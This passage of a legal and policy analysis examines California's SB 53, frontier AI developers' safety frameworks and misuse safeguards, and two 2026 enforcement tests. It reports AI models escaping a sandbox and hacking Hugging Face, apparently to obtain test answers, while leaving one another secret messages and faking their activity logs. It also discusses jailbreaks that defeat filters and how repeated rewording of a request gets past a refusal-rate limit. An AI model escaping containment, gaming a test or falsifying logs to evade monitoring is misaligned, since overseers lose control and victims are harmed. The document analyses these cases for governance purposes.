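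The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the final version. They asked for 60 days to correct violations and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The law partly addresses this concern about the penalty by tying the amount to the severity of the violation. Their objection to the revenue threshold is stronger. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model, and the governor's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it overlooked smaller models, but the law he signed keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test for its main duties.

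For misuse safeguards, the most serious loss is the duty of reasonable care, because it would have applied to a developer whatever it had promised in its framework. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so some of that duty survives, and people injured in an attack could still sue the developer for negligence. But they could sue only after the attack, and they would have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented it.

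### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, a limit some summaries omit. It covers four failures: not publishing or sending a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under this clause if it doesn't.

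The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is low for companies of this size. It is 0.05 percent of yearly revenue for the developer in the example. If that developer left out the $10 million safeguard from the first section's illustration, it would still save $9 million after paying the maximum for one violation. The state would have to prove ten separate violations to cancel the saving. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, and a court might count each broken promise, each release or each day.

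SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model it covered, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to change its conduct. SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties. The attorney general might be able to seek a court order under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but SB 53 does not guarantee that option.

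The state has no inspectors for these models, so enforcement depends heavily on reports from employees. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a danger or violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

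If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

The duty to follow a published framework makes these whistleblower protections more useful. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who saw a company ignore its own safety policy might have nothing illegal to report. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its framework.

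SB 53's whistleblower protections are weakest on eligibility, because they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains the biological filter probably qualifies, while a salesperson who learns that the company has switched it off for a large customer probably does not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the salesperson for reporting a violation of SB 53, but the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law would not apply. The September amendments also removed contractors, which the committee noted excludes outside auditors and "red-teamers", the people companies hire to attack their models. These outsiders are often the people who find jailbreaks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticized the late changes for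 narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. SB 53 does not protect anyone in these groups for going to the press.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought the new rules unnecessary because general law already protected employees who reported illegal acts. That argument leaves out dangers that are not illegal, which are common under a law with no minimum standard for safeguards. They also considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective. This objection has some merit, and the uncertainty could also discourage employees, who have to judge whether a danger qualifies before they report it.

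### The example release under SB 53

Whether the example developer needed an output filter depends on its framework. The same facts lead to different results under three invented promises:

| Promise in the framework | Release with refusal training but no filter | Jailbreak defeats both safeguards in April |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models | Probably lawful | No clear breach |
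| Refusal training and an output filter | Breach | Probably no breach while both are running |
| Safeguards that withstand 100 hours of expert attack for as long as the model is on sale | Breach unless refusal training alone meets the standard | Breach if experts can find the jailbreak in less time |

The developer that promises the most care runs the greatest legal risk. Releasing the model with no safeguards would probably break any of the three promises. But a developer might be allowed to do this if its framework reserved the right to release a dangerous model without safeguards when the benefits seemed greater, unless a court decided that such a framework was not a protocol for mitigating risk.

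By the day of release in February, the developer must publish a summary of the tests showing that the model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. The summary must mention the filter if the developer added it as a step under the framework. One sentence might be enough, and the developer could redact how the filter works.

The April jailbreak does not by itself make the February report misleading. If the developer had tested the filter properly, its statement that the filter was effective was reasonable at the time. The developer would violate the law by repeating the claim in May, after the researchers had reported the jailbreak. It is less clear whether the developer "makes" a statement by leaving the old report on its website without a correction.

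The developer has no duty to tell the state about the jailbreak, because nobody has been harmed. It doesn't have to publish a new transparency report unless it releases a substantially modified model. Its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. Publishing the model's weights would count as a release, but SB 53 doesn't address whether the safeguards would still work on downloaded copies. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" would have been a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The developer would probably have had 72 hours to inform the attorney general.

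The attorney general would therefore most likely hear of the jailbreak from the researchers or from an employee, and would then compare the filter's performance with the framework. If the framework promised only appropriate safeguards, the developer could leave the filter broken without clearly violating SB 53.

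## What developers' own frameworks promise about misuse safeguards

The frameworks that OpenAI and xAI published in 2026 contain few promises precise enough for anyone to tell whether they have been broken. Both companies commit to "appropriate" safeguards and to releasing a model only if its risk is acceptable. Neither states how many attacks a filter should stop or how long it should resist an expert. xAI published a numerical limit in 2025. California's law made that limit enforceable in January 2026, but xAI dropped it six months later. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also revised their frameworks during 2026.

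### One document or several

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its framework for California and as the public summary of the framework it must give the AI Office as a signatory of the EU Code. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own approach to the most serious risks. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) explained that the older one includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

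This division affects what California can enforce, because SB 53 holds a developer to the framework it publishes under that law. To enforce a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general would have to argue that the two documents form one framework. OpenAI's statement that they "together describe" its practices gives that argument some support, but OpenAI could reply that it has named only the newer document as its California framework. A dispute over a clause of the Preparedness Framework began in February 2026, before the newer document existed, so it did not raise this question in the same form.

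OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for keeping both documents. The Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. A developer that used only the Preparedness Framework would leave a large gap between the risks it managed and those the law covers.

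Anthropic also appears to separate its legal commitments from its own policy. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and the website TensorFeed reports that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. TensorFeed found no such document from Google DeepMind. If none exists, its main framework would also have to satisfy California law.

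xAI has used a single document for both purposes. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with SB 53. Its replacement, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and refers to the EU Code but not to California's law.

### What triggers the safeguards

OpenAI requires misuse safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do using only the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as rival chatbots improve. The model in the example release, which gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, would very likely reach the threshold.

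A model reaches the High threshold for cyber misuse if it removes existing limits on how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's newer document uses much the same descriptions for Tier 2 in both fields. OpenAI also reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, so in practice it applies the thresholds more cautiously than their definitions suggest.

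Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The levels for misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

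xAI relies more on what the user asks than on what the model can do. In December 2025, xAI promised "heightened safeguards" for requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of contributing to mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. In the June 2026 version, xAI promises them for requests that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread such weapons. That is a narrower trigger, because a careful attacker will pose as a student or a vaccine researcher. The attacker's questions might still create a foreseeable risk, but they would not demonstrate any intent.

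### Which safeguards the developers name

For a model above the High threshold, OpenAI promises "robust and effective safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework says the company could argue for its safeguards by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring catches attackers before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI also promises to choose a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The company may therefore have an internal numerical standard, but it does not promise to publish it. It adds that its examples of safeguards are not a "definitive checklist" for any particular launch.

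The Frontier Governance Framework is less specific. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that take account of how it releases the model, wording that closely follows Measure 5.1 of the Code. The framework does not list refusal training or filters that block requests and answers. It mentions classifiers and human review only as ways to monitor a model after launch and check whether it needs more protection. OpenAI's firmest commitment is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently.

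xAI does name its safeguards against biological misuse: training the model to refuse, standing instructions that tell it to refuse, and filters. However, it promises to use them "as appropriate" and reserves the right to change its approach. It also describes a strategy of putting "redundant layers" of safeguards at the critical steps towards an attack. That phrase might count against a release with refusal training alone, although xAI could argue that the standing instructions are a second layer.

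Suppose the developer in the example had copied OpenAI's wording. Its February release would need safeguards that the developer judged sufficient, but these would not have to include a filter. After researchers reported the jailbreak in April, the Preparedness Framework would require the developer to "validate the information being received" and review whether its safeguards were sufficient, but it sets no deadline for a repair. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the developer would update its report on the model if the jailbreak had undermined its case that the risk was acceptable. This promise covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, so it would not apply to a model sold only in California.

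### Who decides, and on what conditions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all keep the final judgment on safety inside the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a committee of the board. The group may seek outside opinions but does not have to. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind requires a "safety case", a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. xAI promises to assess its risks before release but does not say who decides whether they are acceptable.

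OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that a filter prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But this exception makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company with a comparable model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

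xAI's exceptions concern users. In December 2025, xAI allowed its models to answer restricted requests from "vetted, highly trusted users" such as safety auditors and large business customers. It also allowed answers that anyone could easily find with an internet search. The current version lets xAI offer full functionality to a limited set of trusted parties. Exceptions of this kind are useful for legitimate research, but an outsider who sees the model answer a dangerous question cannot be sure that xAI has broken a promise.

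### The promise to halt at the Critical threshold

One promise in the Preparedness Framework looks much easier to check. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard. Critical is the threshold above High, and a model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, noted that the company had not yet specified those safeguards.

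In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior. It was also preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards before release. It released the model two days later and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

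The release does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The clause requires OpenAI to specify a standard, but not to publish it or put it in the framework, so an outsider would struggle to establish whether OpenAI had completed the standard before continuing development. The latest published version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be from April 2025. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

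The Frontier Governance Framework defines its highest cyber tier, Tier 3, in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but OpenAI does not promise to halt when a model reaches it. If Astra meets one definition, it presumably meets the other. The Code requires at least one tier that a model has not reached, so OpenAI would now need a fourth tier in the framework it gives the AI Office, whether or not it adds one to the public summary.

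### Which promises an outsider could check

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check, and promises that safeguards will be good enough are the hardest. Two commitments that xAI has since dropped are included in the table because they were easier to test than most of those that remain.

| Promise | What a check would require |
|---|---|
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days (OpenAI) | Comparing public versions |
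| Publish information about safeguards for models above the High threshold (OpenAI) | Reading the release documents, though they may omit sensitive details |
| Use filters to block detailed help with listed steps towards a biological weapon (xAI, 2025) | An expert with access to the product, who could check only part of it |
| Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (xAI, 2025) | xAI's private test questions, or a good substitute |
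| Set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard (OpenAI) | Internal records |
| Approve a safety case before general release (Google DeepMind) | Internal records |
| Use "appropriate" safeguards or keep risk "acceptable" (OpenAI and xAI) | Internal records and an agreed standard |

A regulator could tell from internal records whether OpenAI had set an efficacy threshold. To judge whether the threshold was demanding, the regulator would need its own view of how much protection a dangerous model should have. Article 55 allows the AI Office to form such a view, but SB 53 does not give California's attorney general that power.

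### The rise and fall of xAI's limit

xAI's number came from a private test of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The condition for release was an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". If the test contained 200 restricted questions, for example, the model could answer no more than nine. In the same document, xAI listed the steps towards a weapon that its filters should block, from planning an attack and evading controls on supplies to particular laboratory methods.

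This commitment was much clearer than one to "appropriate" safeguards, but it left a serious gap. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the 2025 commitment, pointed out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. In the example release, a filter could stay below the limit on plainly worded questions but fail on most questions that used the April jailbreak, so whether the developer had kept its promise would depend on how the limit was read.

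The limit was also fairly weak protection against a persistent user, who might eventually get an answer even if the average rate was low. Suppose each rewording of a restricted question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer. The chance of at least one answer would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent, after 14 attempts and about 90 percent after 45. Real attempts are not independent, and account monitoring might stop the user first.

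The June 2026 version omits the limit and the detailed list of biological steps. xAI refers instead to "risk acceptance criteria" and "risk tiers" but does not state what they are. Several of the document's sentences on the remaining risk are identical to sentences in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month earlier. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. If xAI relies on this document in California, the attorney general could argue that mentioning tiers without describing them does not meet that requirement.

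A published test result is a poor substitute for a limit. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model refused 98 percent of requests on one test related to biological weapons, according to Fortune (2026). That is better than xAI's maximum answer rate requires, although the two tests may differ greatly in difficulty. But Meta could release a later model that scored much lower without breaking a promise, unless it had also committed to a minimum score.

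### Whether the promises became firmer

Revisions since 2025 have gone in different directions, even within one company. xAI became vaguer about biology but firmer about cyberattacks. In December 2025, it relied on its basic refusal policy for cyber misuse because outside tests had placed its models below human professionals. By June 2026, it acknowledged that the most advanced models could give attackers meaningful help, and described refusal training, filters and monitoring to counter this. It also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. The new cyber promises may be hard to enforce in California because SB 53 does not cover attacks that a human directs.

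OpenAI's newer document covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework and adds a yearly review and a public log of changes. Its commitments on safeguards are weaker because it omits the requirement for "robust and effective" protection and the promise to halt. OpenAI has not withdrawn those promises, but they remain only in the older document, which a state court may be unable to enforce as a framework.

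Anthropic made the largest change in structure, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 2.2 (2025) had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The first version, from 2023, had also committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current text consists mainly of a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports with provisions for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders now have more to read and check, but the policy relies more on Anthropic's account of the risk and less on a fixed condition for release.

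Google DeepMind added another set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026. Meta replaced its framework the same month and described the new one as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of this the laws caused. xAI's limit was in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August 2025, before SB 53, and xAI kept it in the framework it wrote for that law, dated two days before the law took effect. The prospect of enforcement in California evidently did not make xAI withdraw a precise promise immediately. xAI dropped the limit when it adopted the vocabulary of the EU Code, about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but the new document does not explain why.

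### Do enforceable promises encourage vague ones?

Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies will write the plans that cost them least, and their warning applies directly to these frameworks. The developer that promises the most runs the greatest legal risk under SB 53, so a cautious lawyer would advise replacing a number such as xAI's with an adjective. The company could do this without making its model any less safe.

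California's low fines weaken this argument somewhat, but bad publicity and private lawsuits probably matter more to companies of this size. A person injured in an attack could use a broken numerical promise as evidence of negligence, which would be much harder to do with a promise of appropriate care.

Developers also have a good technical reason to avoid fixed lists of safeguards, because a filter that works well this year may be obsolete the next. xAI justifies its freedom to change safeguards by its commitment to continual improvement. The risk of obsolescence is a weaker reason to avoid promising a result, since a developer could commit to a minimum level of resistance to attack and replace the filter whenever it found a better way to reach that level.

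Publishing these frameworks should put some pressure on companies that promise too little, because outsiders can compare what each company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and identified shared features such as thresholds that trigger new safeguards. These comparisons go out of date quickly. METR used 2025 versions of the policies, and by late 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had all replaced theirs.

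A more recent ranking suggests that comparing companies can expose a poor performer without necessarily changing its behavior. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Mistral, which has signed the EU Code, came last, below Meta, which refused to sign. The index grades companies on many subjects besides misuse safeguards, so the ranking is only loosely related to the wording of their frameworks.

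SB 53 also requires companies to publish their reasons for material changes to their frameworks. When a company removes a clear promise, such as a numerical commitment, readers can compare it with the explanation for its removal. The requirement does not help when a framework was vague from the start, because it contained no specific commitment whose removal the company would have to justify.

The best of these replies is that a signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office why its tiers and safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Just calling them "appropriate" would not be an adequate explanation. The public versions of the OpenAI and xAI frameworks may therefore be vaguer than the confidential ones. This requirement lets the AI Office question a weak standard and hold the company to a strong one, but it does not help California's attorney general, who enforces the published text.

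## Two early tests of SB 53

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, an AI watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation that a company had broken the law. It accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Both cases concerned what a model might do by itself, so neither tested a safeguard against misuse by customers. They do show that it is hard to enforce rules a company has worded itself, and that serious incidents can fall outside the law's reporting requirement.

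### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these "misalignment safeguards".

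Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the clause slightly differently, as requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model reaches High in any category. A breach of that requirement would be easier to prove, because the attorney general could establish fairly quickly that a report was missing but would need OpenAI's internal records to show that the safeguards were missing.

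OpenAI had some protection against misuse by customers. According to Intelligibberish, it automatically routed some requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. That limits the help a hacker can get, but it doesn't stop a model from misleading OpenAI's own staff.

The attorney general would probably find the disputed promise easier to enforce than one about human hackers, because SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control but not cyberattacks that a person directs.

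### Two readings of the clause

The Midas Project read the clause as applying to any model with High cyber capability. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the safeguards are necessary only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

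OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out sabotage. But the rule OpenAI had published may have been different. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

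The timing could also cause OpenAI legal trouble, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. If the safety report only explained what the clause had always meant, OpenAI did not need to change its framework. But if the report added a new condition, the attorney general could argue that the published framework still bound OpenAI on the day of release and that OpenAI could not amend it through a separate document.

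Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not, citing substitute tests and the findings of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The company acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. SB 53 does not let the attorney general test the model, so the state would have to rely largely on OpenAI's results or hire experts to dispute them.

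It is hard to predict how a court would resolve the ambiguity. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here would give developers a reason to write clearly. But SB 53 imposes penalties, and a company facing one can argue that it was entitled to fair warning of what the law prohibited. If courts accepted that argument, a developer could lower its risk of a penalty by making its promises less clear.

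SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading the public, so an honest misreading might excuse OpenAI's statement that it had complied. The duty to follow the framework has no similar exemption, so good faith would help OpenAI less against a claim that it broke that duty.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had acted on the complaint. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The low floor also makes the state's case harder, because the state has no other standard to enforce if OpenAI's wording turns out to require nothing.

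The same difficulty could arise with a misuse safeguard. Suppose the developer in the example had promised an output filter for models that give novices substantial help with biological weapons "under realistic conditions". It could release the model without a filter and argue that its laboratory tests were not realistic. There would be much less room for dispute about whether the filter was required if the developer had promised to add it whenever novices using the model passed a named test by a stated margin.

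### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. It had confined the models to an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

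The news site Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group. OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so their report does not determine whether the company took reasonable precautions.

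Switching off the filters was not careless in itself, and the EU Code also calls for testing a version with few safeguards. But during such a test, the developer has to protect outsiders by isolating the model and monitoring it.

### Why SB 53 reportedly required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The table compares the July events with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident:

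| Kind of incident | The July events |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that results in death or injury | No reported theft or tampering, and no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no reported harm near the law's minimum for a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
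| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The first three require injury or very large damage, so the state had little choice about those. Lawmakers had also weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents before passing the bill in 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

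How the clause on deception applies is less clear. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. According to the METR investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

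The state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. It could have argued that agents able to hide a large attack from their developer might cause far more harm next time. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and were not close to causing mass casualties. The investigators published their findings in late August, after Snow had testified, so the Office of Emergency Services may not have known about the faked logs when it reached its view. No court has ruled on the question.

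Even if OpenAI had nothing to report, it could still have violated SB 53 in July by breaking its own framework or misleading the public about the risks of using its models internally. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A duty to report every minor breach could overwhelm the office with reports, but the state could exempt minor breaches and still require a report whenever a model escapes and attacks another company. Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. That is plausible if the failure of OpenAI's controls increased the risk of critical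 harm, which was a condition of that bill's reporting duty.

### The laws that states used instead

State officials turned to older laws not written for AI. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states, not including California, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. Alabama followed with a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

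The 15 attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking in internal tests until it could show it could control them. A temporary halt is a reasonable response to an escape. A long one would weaken misuse safeguards, because developers use these tests to find out how much a model could help a criminal and how strong its protections need to be.

By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI. A binding agreement that the company signed in 2025, when the state cleared its corporate restructuring, gave him another possible source of authority. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting.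 At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as announced in California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state could therefore seek internal records without relying on SB 53.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's safety or rights. The title page does not cite SB 53, although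 a breach of SB 53 could support a claim that a business practice was unlawful.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI includes safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them from its experimental ones. The complaint also alleges that the company assured the public it kept its experiments under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. No court has yet decided these allegations.

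If the suit succeeds, California's general laws could do part of what SB 1047 would have done had Newsom not vetoed it. A court would judge whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough, regardless of what its framework promised, and could fine the company and order it to improve them.

The same case would be harder to bring over the example release. Hugging Face was a victim, but the April jailbreak has harmed nobody, so the state would have more difficulty showing a public nuisance. Its best claim would probably be that the developer misled customers, if the developer kept advertising the filter as effective after learning of the jailbreak. A lawsuit against one company would give other developers only limited guidance on how strong their filters must be.

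### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the change would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

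The proposal would have addressed part of the problem that the July incident exposed. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify. An escape in which a model only posted on a public website might not qualify, and KQED reported that another OpenAI model had done roughly that. The proposal also wouldn't have strengthened protection against customers who misuse a model after release.

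Some critics suspected a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the view of Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs that large firms can. The objection is weaker if the new rules apply only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's safeguard duties do. Kimura also accepted that such protections might be necessary as models become more capable.

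OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and the Legislature evidently did not widen the reporting duty in time. On 18 September, Newsom was still asking for advice on whether to update the definition of a critical safety incident. Lawmakers did pass two bills on independent verification and AI auditors, which Newsom signed that month.

### The governor's order and the proposals that followed

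News coverage presented Newsom's September order as a direction to develop safety rules, but it imposed no new duties on developers. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The agency had to consider whether four changes were feasible and likely to work:

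- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits
- having independent verifiers check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for shutting down frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- adding loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones to those that companies must report

Some of these ideas, including the kill switch, came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

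None of the four would require refusal training, a filter or any other particular misuse safeguard, even though Newsom's stated reasons for the order included apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. Independent checks of frameworks could do the most to prevent misuse, depending on what the verifiers check. A weak filter will still pass if they only confirm that the developer has described it accurately. If they can also reject a framework because its safeguards are inadequate, developers will no longer make the final decision about how much protection is enough.

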